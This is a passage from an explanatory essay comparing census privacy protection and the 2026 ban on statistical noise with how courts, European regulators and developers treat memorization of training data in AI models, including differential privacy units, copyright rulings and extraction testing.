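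The one-year results were also an easy case, because they cover no place with fewer than 20,000 people, and protecting people is simplest in large areas. The five-year results combine five years of answers and go down to block groups, which are one step larger than blocks. The Census Bureau (2026) said on December 4 that it was working toward releasing them in January. They will be only a partial test, since four of the five years of data went through the old methods. The first five-year edition entirely without noise will be the one for 2029.

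Accounts differ on whether the Bureau will discontinue anything. In July, the Data Foundation reported the department's assurance that the order would not end any statistical product. In August, Talking Points Memo reported, based on notes taken by audience members, that officials on the conference panel had confirmed that the Bureau would stop publishing entire datasets. Jarosz and colleagues, who took their own notes, report instead that the order would reduce the data available in County Business Patterns, which counts firms and jobs by industry, and that the Bureau was considering alternatives.

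### What the 2030 census may lose

The Bureau had planned the 2030 census around noise, so it has had to change its research programme. Officials told the August panel that they would try to keep as many of the redistricting tables as confidentiality allowed. They also warned that the last redistricting file without noise dated from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no counts of people old enough to vote, and block figures only for some areas. Jarosz and colleagues take this to mean that states should expect less detail in 2030. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR story carried by Connecticut Public, also raised the possibility that key redistricting statistics would disappear.

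The attack on the 2010 tables gives a reason to believe these forecasts. The block tables in that attack were already coarsened by age, yet they could still be used to reconstruct records, and those records would have matched people's real answers more often without swapping. Moderate coarsening therefore won't be enough to protect people on small blocks. The Bureau would need much broader categories, larger areas or fewer tables. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, so even some county figures may be hard to publish. It also notes that schools may get ages only in groups of five or ten years when they need single years. Nobody knows yet how much detail the Bureau will remove.

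In mid-2027 the Bureau intends to release a demonstration product along with a simulated version of the confidential census file. Outside researchers will be able to measure both accuracy and risk by comparing the protected tables with the unprotected data behind them. They could not make this comparison in 2019, so this part of the new plan is better than what happened before 2020.

Jarosz and colleagues also describe leaked planning documents that cite the order as a reason to stop collecting race, ethnicity and sexual orientation in the 2030 census. Officials may not adopt the plan, but if they did, the census would produce no counts by race to protect, and lawyers in voting-rights cases would lose their main evidence on where minority voters live.

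### The lawsuit in Florida

While the department was preparing to abandon noise, it was also defending the 2020 census in court. On September 15, 2025, two groups of young Republicans in Florida sued over the methods behind the 2020 figures, amid what WUSF (2025) described as a growing Republican attack on them. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a chronology of the case, lists differential privacy and imputation as the original targets. Imputation fills in people the census failed to count by inferring them from records or similar households, and the suit challenged its use for residents of places such as nursing homes and student housing. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Florida, joined the suit in November.

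Three federal judges dismissed the case on February 3, 2026, because the plaintiffs had sued too late. They had four years from the release of the figures and missed that deadline by about five weeks, even counting from the redistricting file of August 12, 2021. The judges let them try again, and they filed a new complaint two weeks later.

The new complaint was about imputation. The plaintiffs asked for a nationwide recount, in which the Bureau would directly contact an estimated 18.8 million people it had missed, and argued that Florida would otherwise have gained a House seat. Objecting to noise would not have helped their argument about the seat, because the Bureau had added no noise to the state populations it published.

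On July 7 the judges dismissed the case for good. *Opinion & Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026) rejects all three injuries the plaintiffs claimed: diluted votes, lost federal funding, and bad information for Donalds as a member of Congress. The judges added that the suit would have been too late anyway, since by their reasoning the time to sue over the data under the census law the plaintiffs used ran out in August 2025. In 2021, the voters in Alabama's lawsuit over the same data had been too early to show any harm.

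The plaintiffs appealed directly to the Supreme Court, which is allowed in some cases heard by a three-judge panel. On October 14 the federal government asked the justices to uphold the dismissal. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* presents two questions: whether the plaintiffs have the right to challenge imputation, and whether they sued in time. The justices were due to consider the case at their private conference on November 13, and as of November 28 the Supreme Court's docket for *No. 26-205* (2026) recorded no ruling. Even if the plaintiffs win on both questions, the Court would not have decided whether the Bureau may lawfully add noise to census data.

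## How courts, regulators and developers treat memorization now

Between June 2025 and July 2026, courts in the United States, England and Germany ruled on what AI models trained on books, photographs and songs retain of their training data. European privacy regulators have been working on the same problem for personal data. The courts and regulators all care whether someone can get the data back out, but none has set a numerical limit on memorization.

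### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known authors, including Herbert Grönemeyer. Klos's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI's training on the lyrics was undisputed. GEMA's evidence was that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word when asked simple questions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

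On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour in its case against OpenAI. It found two separate acts of copying, one when the model memorized the lyrics and another when the chatbot displayed them. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court applied this exception to the copies OpenAI made while assembling its training data, but not to the training itself.

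The judges also had to rule out coincidence, which the Census Bureau had failed to do when it first announced its attack on the 2010 tables. According to the court's press release, they compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and decided the texts were too long and complex to match by chance. This is a rough test for coincidence, but a reasonable one for whole verses, because guessing explains almost none of the long matches in the experiments on novels. It would be much less reliable for a short refrain.

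Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court held OpenAI responsible, rather than its users, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models. The court rejected GEMA's claim that OpenAI had violated the authors' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. An output filter would not be enough to comply, because the lyrics would remain in the weights. OpenAI would have to remove them from the model or keep the model off German servers. The case is now before Munich's higher regional court.

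The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case against Suno, an American maker of song-generating software. GEMA based the case on six songs. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) names "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young". *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' newsletter The Freelance, reports that the judges heard academic research on extracting training data and compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which discards some detail but still holds the work. The court also found that Suno had bypassed download restrictions to take the songs from YouTube. Because Suno had trained its model in the United States, the judges spent about 30 pages on the American doctrine of fair use and decided that it did not excuse the company. Suno must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026).

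The comparison with an MP3 works for a song that someone has recovered from the model, but it is misleading for most training data. Any music player can play the song in an MP3 file, whereas researchers can recover only a small fraction of what a model trained on.

### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty had dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in Britain. Its remaining claim was under a law against importing or distributing an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the weights were such a copy, whether or not they contained any of its photographs, because making them in Britain would have infringed its rights.

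In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, holding that an infringing copy must be a copy. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes the passage. According to Adde (2026), she also found that the weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs.

The two courts disagree less than lawyers have suggested. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* describes a sharp contrast between them, and The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the English one. But the courts had different evidence. GEMA showed the judges lyrics that the model had produced. Getty argued that it did not need to show a copy in the weights, so the judge never had to weigh proof that someone had extracted one. A model can store lyrics that it reproduces on request without storing any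 of the photographs in a particular lawsuit.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). If Getty wins, a developer's liability may depend on how it releases its model. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stable Diffusion's weights enter Britain only when someone downloads them. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably be lawful. Such a rule would favour hosted services over open-weight models, although outsiders can test open weights for memorization much more thoroughly.

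### American rulings and the value of a filter

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors argued that the weights of Anthropic's Claude models held compressed copies of their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of a federal court in California accepted this for the sake of argument and still ruled that the training was fair use. The authors had not claimed that any copy reached Claude's users, and Anthropic had put software between the model and the public to prevent that. Alsup wrote that the authors would have a different case if copies had reached users. Anthropic lost on its library of pirated books and agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement that did not cover claims about its models' outputs.

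Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The experts had not gotten any Llama model to produce more than 50 words from a plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed for extraction, and Chhabria considered that too little to matter. The later book study found almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B but most of the first Harry Potter novel, so a different author could have brought much stronger evidence. Chhabria's decision bound only the thirteen authors who sued.

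Under Alsup's reasoning, a good output filter matters a great deal, while under the Munich court's it is irrelevant to what the weights contain. The US Copyright Office took a position between them in its May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training. It reasoned that if a model can output a close copy of a work that the prompt did not supply, the work must exist in some form in the weights, so copying or distributing those weights may infringe copyright. But the Office also thought effective limits on output should help a developer who claims fair use. The report is advisory and does not bind courts.

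The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also focuses on output. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training content. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms and give rights holders a way to complain. The code does not require a particular test or success rate for the safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

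In the court cases, authors and agencies had to produce their own evidence of copying. Developers therefore did not need to show that leakage was low. It was enough that their opponents had failed to extract much, and that failure is weak evidence of safety.

### When a model counts as anonymous

European privacy law puts the burden on the developer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people and exempts anonymous information. If a model counts as anonymous, its developer does not have to delete or correct information about people in the weights, because the law treats the weights as containing no personal data. In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, when a model trained on personal data qualifies as anonymous.

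The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets a two-part test. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of getting such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. A regulator has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

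The EDPB's test applies to every person in the training data, so it is much stricter than requiring a low average rate of extraction. A model can memorize almost nothing and still output one person's address whenever a user asks for it. Differential privacy also protects each individual, but under a stated epsilon, whereas the EDPB gave no number for "insignificant".

The EDPB did give regulators a list of evidence to examine. They can check whether the developer avoided collecting personal data, filtered the data it had, and used methods such as differential privacy in training. They can also check who tested the model and how, including whether the tests used membership inference or tried to make the model repeat its training text. The EDPB cautions that withstanding well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. Testing should be more demanding for a public model than for one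 that only a company's employees can use. If the developer's documents do not convince the regulator that the measures worked, the regulator may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Developers have a strong incentive to seek anonymous status for their models. In the EDPB's view, if a company unlawfully trains a model on personal data and then makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to its later use, and the unlawful training should not make that use unlawful.

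### Hamburg's objection

Five months before that opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority had concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models never store personal data. The paper explains that a model splits text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights contain only the statistical relationships between such tokens, for example that "ller" is more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. According to the authority, these relationships describe the German language and hold no information about Mia Müller.

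The authority then compared tokens with identifiers that the EU's highest court has classed as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a fragment such as "ller", each of these refers to a particular person or to something that belongs to one.

The Hamburg authority also gave little weight to extraction attacks. A model can produce a true statement about someone by chance, and checking whether it came from the training data usually requires access to that data. The EU court disregards methods of identifying people that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and the authority thought attacks on models might be both. It therefore concluded that nobody can demand deletion from a model, though people can make such claims about a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In its view, a company that uses a model would also not be responsible if the developer had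 trained it unlawfully.

The argument about fragments would also mean that a text file contains no personal data, because it stores a name as numbers for individual characters that software must put back together. The question is whether someone can recover a fact about Mia Müller from the weights, which is how Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorization. Hamburg's point about chance is much stronger, since many extraction studies had no chance baseline. Its point about effort was weakening by 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a novel for researchers who had simply asked.

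The Hamburg paper also cites guidance from Denmark's regulator, which compared a model to a statistical report. The regulator reasoned that such a report is not personal data because it contains only aggregated results. The 2010 census tables are a counterexample. They contained only totals, but the Bureau's team could still rebuild individual records from them.

Other regulators have taken a different view from Hamburg's, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) says that language models can reproduce personal information word for word.

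### Testing by attack in France

France's regulator, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) tells developers to look first for warning signs, including names or exact birth dates in the training data, duplicates, unusual records, a model with many weights for the amount of data, and training without differential privacy. The experiments on language models support the warnings about duplicates and unusual records. A developer who finds no warning signs still cannot assume that the model is safe.

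In most cases the developer must then attack its own model, starting with easy methods and moving to harder ones. The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital may stop there if it is willing to assume the medical reports are equally easy to extract. Or it can keep testing to find out how exposed the reports are, which affects how strictly it has to protect the model.

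Under the CNIL's guidance, the use of a service built on a model may fall outside the GDPR even if the model itself does not. The company can give users no access to the weights, restrict who uses the service and alter its outputs, but these measures must make extraction of personal data sufficiently unlikely. The company must always test this by attacking the whole service, and the CNIL recommends giving customers enough documentation to check the conclusion. Developers of open-weight models cannot take this route, because anyone can run the weights without the protections.

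An analysis can also go out of date as attacks improve, so the CNIL advises developers to repeat it. If someone does extract personal data, the developer may have to report a breach within 72 hours, and the CNIL can order it to retrain or withdraw the model. The developer is not necessarily at fault if it tested properly and nobody could have foreseen the new method. This is a sensible way to handle attacks that improve after release, but withdrawing a model does little good once thousands of people have downloaded it.

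The CNIL sets no success rate at which an attack becomes "insignificant". Two companies could therefore run the same test, get the same result and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies to them.

### The draft rules of July 2026

The EDPB is now revising its general approach to anonymity. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for public comment until October 30. Under the draft, data is anonymous if no one can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person from it. Data that fails any of these three tests needs further analysis.

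Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the EDPB's draft, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the institute has no means of identifying the patients, the excerpts may be anonymous in its hands, even though the hospital still knows who the patients are. A company that rents access to someone else's language model might make a similar argument, since it has neither the weights nor the training data.

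Public releases are harder to defend. The EDPB mentions a case in which the EU's highest court judged a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, because they were among its intended readers and have better research skills than most people. By that reasoning, the developer of an open-weight model should have to consider both ordinary users and the researchers who attack such models.

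Under the draft, whether an attack matters also depends on whether its answers are precise and reliable enough to be used to single someone out and treat them differently. By this standard, the Bureau's attack on the 2010 tables would matter for distinctive residents, but hardly for the population as a whole, where guessing did about as well as the attack.

On the same day, the board published a draft on collecting training data from the web, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It recommends leaving out websites that typically hold certain kinds of data, filtering the collected text for recognizable patterns, and replacing real data with artificial data where feasible. These steps reduce what a model could memorize but do not show what it has memorized, so a developer that wants to call its model anonymous would still need the tests.

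### What developers publish

Developers usually describe a new model in a technical report or a "system card", which covers its abilities and risks. The most useful figures on memorization have come from reports on open-weight models. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta gives the largest model's exact-copy rates as 1.13 percent on 50-token passages and 3.91 percent on 1,000-token passages, and calls these rates low. In its 2024 report on Gemma 2, Google gives a rate below 0.1 percent on the 50-token test. Google also searched the memorized text for personal data and found none of the kind it considers most sensitive.

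System cards for hosted models tend to describe precautions against memorization. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 reports that the company removed duplicates from the training data and filtered it. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 describes filtering to reduce personal information. Neither card gives a memorization rate, so readers cannot tell how well the precautions worked.

Even the published rates would not meet the EDPB's test, because they are averages over many passages and the test applies to every individual. George Orwell's publisher could not have learned from Meta's averages that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984*. The 50-token test also misses much of what a broader search can extract, and developers usually report their rates without saying how many matches would occur by chance.

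Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps without the training data. Ahmed and colleagues did test four hosted systems, but they used well-known books rather than private records.

### Limits, and who can check them

The next table compares these practices with the census.

| | Stated limit | Who set it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 census tables | A secret swapping rate | Census Bureau | The tables, but not the rate |
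| 2020 redistricting file | Epsilon of 19.61 | A committee of senior Bureau officials | The settings and the method |
| VaultGemma | Epsilon of 2 per sequence | Google | The weights, but not the training data |
| Other open-weight models | Usually none | The developer | The weights, for any text they think to try |
| Hosted models | Usually none | The developer | Only the answers |
| EU privacy law | "Insignificant" likelihood | Regulators, case by case | Whatever the developer shares |

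Most model developers protect data more like the Census Bureau did in 2010 than like it did in 2020. They don't state how strong their protections are, so the public has to trust that they are adequate. If a filter's failure rate is secret, for example, outsiders can't argue about whether it is too high. The Bureau's 2020 limit on privacy loss was weak, but it was public, so users could argue that it was too high or too low.

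VaultGemma is the main exception, because Google stated a limit on privacy loss, called epsilon, in advance. Outsiders can attack the model's weights, and a successful extraction might expose a mistake, but they cannot repeat the training to confirm epsilon because Google has not released the data. Google chose the limit itself, without a consultation like the Census Bureau's.

European regulators consulted the public on the wording of the rules but did not set the level of protection, so each developer makes the first judgment about its own model. The Commerce Department's 2026 order leaves a similar gap because it bans noise without specifying how much disclosure risk the Census Bureau may accept.

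The court rulings may also discourage developers from publishing more about what their models memorize. The Census Bureau announced successful attacks on its own tables, but an AI company that did the same with its model would take a bigger legal risk, because under the Munich ruling every memorized song it reported could be an infringement. The EDPB's approach avoids part of this problem by having developers show their test results to a regulator. But confidential results do not help an author or a patient who wants to know what a model has memorized.

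## How a census differs from a training corpus

A patient whose medical details are in a training corpus wants nobody to learn them, while an author whose published book is in it wants nobody to copy the book. Someone who answers the census is in a somewhat different position from both, because their answers are in one record that the law keeps secret. Such differences limit how much of the Census Bureau's experience a model developer can use.

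### One person, many documents

Each resident should appear in the census once, so a limit on what one record can reveal protects one person. Text does not divide up this way, because people write about each other. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children and then tells Charlie the news. If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages still reveal the divorce. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves Bob's conversation with Charlie, in which Alice took no part. In a real case from the Enron emails, an employee sent a colleague their wife's Social Security number to arrange insurance. She did not work there, so a promise to protect each employee's own data would not have covered her.

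A developer that trains a model with differential privacy has to choose what unit of text the guarantee protects. For VaultGemma, Google chose sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each sequence may hold part of a long essay or, because Google packed short documents together, posts by several strangers.

Suppose Bob's ten-digit phone number is in VaultGemma's training data. If Google had trained the model without it, the model's chance of giving the number correctly when asked would be about one in ten billion, the same as guessing ten random digits. With an epsilon of 2, each sequence that includes the number can multiply that chance by up to 7.39, and the model's delta adds a little each time.

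| Sequences that include the number | Highest chance of a correct answer under the guarantee |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 | just under 1 in a billion |
| 5 | about 3 in a million |
| 10 | about 6% |
| 50 | no limit |

The guarantee stops offering protection at 12 sequences, where the calculated figure exceeds 100 percent. These figures are upper limits, and the model may need many more repetitions before it learns the number. But Google expects the same pattern in practice. It explains in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

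Comparing VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 with the 19.61 that the Bureau chose for the redistricting file is therefore misleading. The Bureau's figure covers a person, while VaultGemma's covers one sequence, so someone whose address appears in ten sequences has a combined epsilon of 20 for that address. Household size limits this multiplication in a census, but nothing limits it in text, where a fact can stay sensitive however many people write about it. Brown and colleagues point out that more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for over a year before they published anything.

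Books have the same problem. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences, so a single copy has a combined epsilon of almost 200. The guarantee still makes the model unlikely to reproduce a passage that occurs only once, but it does not stop the model from learning the plot or reproducing a passage that hundreds of websites quote.

Developers can choose a unit of protection larger than a single record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways of protecting everything that one user contributed. One strengthens the guarantee for single records until it covers a user's whole set, and the other limits each user's combined influence during training. One reason to protect more than single items, given in *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026), is that training that protects only single items can still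 reveal patterns across a whole conversation. Google also recommends per-user protection where the data clearly belong to particular users, as in a chat service. Most web pages are not linked to a user account, and even in a chat service one person can write about another.

Brown and colleagues think the ideal unit would be the secret itself, wherever it appears. To use it, a developer would have to know where every secret begins and ends, and differential privacy is attractive largely because it works without that knowledge. In *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide written mostly at Google, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues also consider the choice of unit essential to understanding any guarantee, and difficult for text. The census lesson that a custodian should publish its epsilon is much weaker for a language model, because readers also need to know the unit and how often the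 data repeat, and only the developer can count the repetitions.

### Memorization that people want

The Census Bureau's purpose is to publish totals, so nobody needs a copy of any one person's record. But users of a language model often want exact text, such as a clause from a statute or a verse of the King James Bible, and they want facts that few documents mention. When Ramesh and colleagues tested whether privately trained models could learn about new AI products, they included several articles that mentioned the same product, such as the chatbot DeepSeek, because differential privacy would have kept the model from learning anything that only one example contained.

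Mireshghallah uses four invented medical notes to show that repetition is a poor guide to what a model should keep. Two of the notes mention that the hospital's only CT scanner is broken, which could help someone identify the hospital. Another mentions that a lumbar puncture requires local anaesthetic, which is useful and harmless. In her example, a privately trained model generates text that includes the broken scanner, because two notes mention it, but omits the anaesthetic, because only one does.

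The Bureau could allocate more of its privacy budget to the tables that mattered most, because it had designed the tables and knew what each one contained. A developer with trillions of tokens can do this only roughly, for example by protecting personal blogs more strictly than Wikipedia. It also cannot aim for a memorization rate of zero, or let users judge it by a single average, because both treat memorizing a Bible verse the same as memorizing a private email.

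### Secret answers and public web pages

US law requires people to answer the census and requires the Bureau to keep their answers secret. Most of the text in a training corpus was already on the web, but Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that this does not settle the privacy question. They describe a real person, Peter W., whose phone number, fax number and addresses GPT-2 could complete. He had put his contact details in a report to the government several years earlier. GPT-2 had also trained on a transcript of several thousand chat messages about sensitive political topics, whose writers probably did not know that anyone had recorded them.

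Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' messages with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 0.1, and advertises the result as private. Peter W. tries the model and it outputs his phone number. The company has kept its guarantee, because the guarantee covers only the customers' messages, but Peter W. is unlikely to be satisfied with that. Tramèr and colleagues worry that such cases will make people distrust differential privacy even where it covers all the data, as in the US census.

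Tramèr and colleagues compare the model with someone who collects a stranger's scattered personal details and posts them in one place, which does harm even if each detail was already public. The comparison is a reply to the objection that whoever put the information on the web caused the harm. It is convincing for a chat log or an old address that takes effort to find, but much weaker for a company's phone number on its own website.

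Under the Bureau's test, Alice's guess about Bob is a disclosure only if she could not have made it without his answers. If Bob's number is on twenty web pages, removing one page from the training data changes almost nothing, so by that test the page discloses nothing. People care about how much easier the number is to find with the model than with an ordinary web search, which the census experiments did not have to measure.

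Brown and colleagues also point out that people can edit or delete a web page, but a model trained on the old version may preserve it. They conclude that developers should train only on text that its writers intended for the public. Few developers could follow this rule now because much of the value of current training data seems to come from its enormous size and loose selection, as Tramèr and colleagues note.

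### Copying instead of exposure

A novelist whose book is in a training corpus has no secret to protect. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that limits designed for privacy are both too strict and too loose for copyright. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free for others to use. It also permits some quotation, parody and research, and it eventually expires. A limit on everything a model learns from a book would block many of these lawful uses. It could also miss unlawful copying, for example if a developer left a novel out of the training data but included a website that reproduces long extracts from it.

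Copyright law may also be less strict than differential privacy about what a model contains. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak imagine a model whose weights encode its entire training set. Such a model would completely violate differential privacy, but they think it might not infringe copyright if it never output anything similar to the protected works. The Munich court was later stricter, treating the storage of lyrics in OpenAI's models as copying.

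Vyas and his co-authors proposed a rule that, for any prompt, a model should be at most a fixed number of times as likely to output a given text as a "safe" model trained without the work in question. Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy this rule and still let a user copy training text word for word. The rule limits each prompt separately, so a user can recover a few bits of the text with one prompt and a few more with the next until the passage is complete. Asghar and Kaafar defeated Australia's TableBuilder similarly, by combining many answers that each revealed little. At least one lesson from official statistics therefore applies to copyright too, namely that limiting what each answer reveals does not limit what many answers reveal together.

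Cohen also proved that differential privacy protects careful users from accidental copying if at most one item in the training data derives from any given copyrighted work. A dataset that contains a parody, for example, cannot also contain the original. VaultGemma's training data would not meet this condition, because a single novel split into 98 sequences violates it.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee weakens as the collection grows. Suppose a careful user would copy a protected work one time in a billion when using a model that had never seen it. For a model trained with an epsilon of 5 on 200,000 copyrighted works, Cohen's formula allows that risk to rise to about 3 percent. He expects better assumptions would lower this figure, and thinks preparing suitable data is expensive but feasible for tens of thousands of items. That might be enough for a specialized collection, but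 a general-purpose model trains on far more.

### Taking a release back

Nobody can withdraw the 2010 census tables or the downloaded copies of VaultGemma, so both needed protection that would hold against future attacks. According to the *VaultGemma* report, extraction is a much greater risk for open weights in general, because attackers have full access to them.

A hosted model is more like TableBuilder than a published table, because its operator can still change it or shut it down. This weakens the census lesson that protection must be strong enough on the first day. But the operator can't take back text that someone has already extracted, and it may not notice a patient attacker who spreads requests over many accounts.

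Hosting a model also puts its users' privacy at risk. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the largest models don't run on ordinary devices, so users must send their messages and documents to the company hosting the model. A smaller model that runs on a phone would keep that data on the phone, but it might be too inaccurate to use if trained with strong privacy protections. A developer may therefore protect the people in its training data but leave its customers with less privacy. The Bureau never faced this choice, because people can read census tables without sending it any information.

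Withdrawing a dataset does not remove the models already trained on it. The Pile, a large public collection of text, went offline after a copyright complaint, and the makers of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, took it down after finding that it included links to child sexual abuse material. In 2026, Ramesh and colleagues were still using GPT-J, a model trained on the Pile.

### Checking against the original data

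Ramesh and colleagues chose GPT-J because they knew what was in its training data, the Pile. They could be sure the model had never seen their test articles, which they could not have established for most commercial models. When a dataset disappears, even for good reasons, outside researchers lose one of their few chances to test a model properly.

Only the Census Bureau could check its attack against the confidential answers, but outsiders knew that nearly every resident was in the file and which questions each household had answered. Someone testing a language model often doesn't know whether a text was in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that several studies of image models used a closed Google collection of web images as their "public" data and protected ImageNet, which any researcher can download, as the "private" data.

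This limits the lesson that an institution should attack its own releases. Developers can do so more thoroughly than anyone else, as Google did with VaultGemma, but outsiders cannot check the result while the training data stay closed. Lawsuits are one way to open the data to inspection. Cohen suggests that a developer should pay for an infringing output if the copied work appears too often in the training data, and that experts for each side could examine the data to find out. This might settle a dispute over a novel, but few people would sue to learn whether a model has stored their phone number.

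### Who can demand a change

According to Rosenblatt and colleagues, the Bureau read the census law and a 2002 confidentiality law as requiring advanced protection against reconstruction, an attack nobody foresaw when Congress passed those laws. The Bureau therefore had a legal reason to replace swapping before any outsider was known to have attacked its data. Congress can rewrite the laws, and a cabinet secretary could ban noise by order. The Bureau also publishes the only complete count, so people who dislike its tables have to take their objections to the Bureau.

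A company's customers can go to a competitor, but they don't represent the public well. They notice wrong answers, while the people whose text is in the corpus often aren't customers and rarely learn of a leak. The consultation over the 2020 census was also biased towards accuracy, even though the Census Bureau had a legal duty of secrecy. A developer that copied the consultation but not the legal duty would probably give the people in its corpus very little protection.

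Courts partly make up for this. They have helped authors more than they have helped critics of the census, because authors can recognize their own words in a model's output and prove they wrote them. A person who suspects that a model has stored a private detail has a harder time proving it, so regulators such as the CNIL are the more promising route for privacy.

### The case for the comparison

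Many specialists would say that these differences matter less than what the two problems share. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines et al., 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop of experts from industry, universities and government, treats published statistics and released models as posing the same kind of risk. Both can allow someone to reconstruct individual records, even after names are removed from the data. The review also notes that the theory often assumes each person contributes one data point, although people contribute many to ordinary datasets such as an online service's logs. On this view, scattered data are a familiar problem that a larger unit of protection can solve, and Cohen's theorem suggests that this solution could sometimes work for authors too.

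The argument is right about leakage. The theorems on reconstruction and on adding up privacy losses apply to novels as well as census forms, and the failure of the per-prompt copyright rule shows what can happen when a designer neglects them. But the proposed solution assumes that someone can find the right unit to protect, which is realistic only for some training data.

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes is in much the same position as the Bureau. It knows which notes concern which patient, has a duty to keep them secret, and can test the finished model against the originals. Patients may still appear in each other's notes, for example as relatives, but the hospital can find many of these mentions. For a general-purpose model trained on the web, nobody has a list of the people in the data, and the developer cannot ask them what they consider private. If the hospital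 starts from such a model, its privacy guarantee covers only the notes, not what the model learned earlier.
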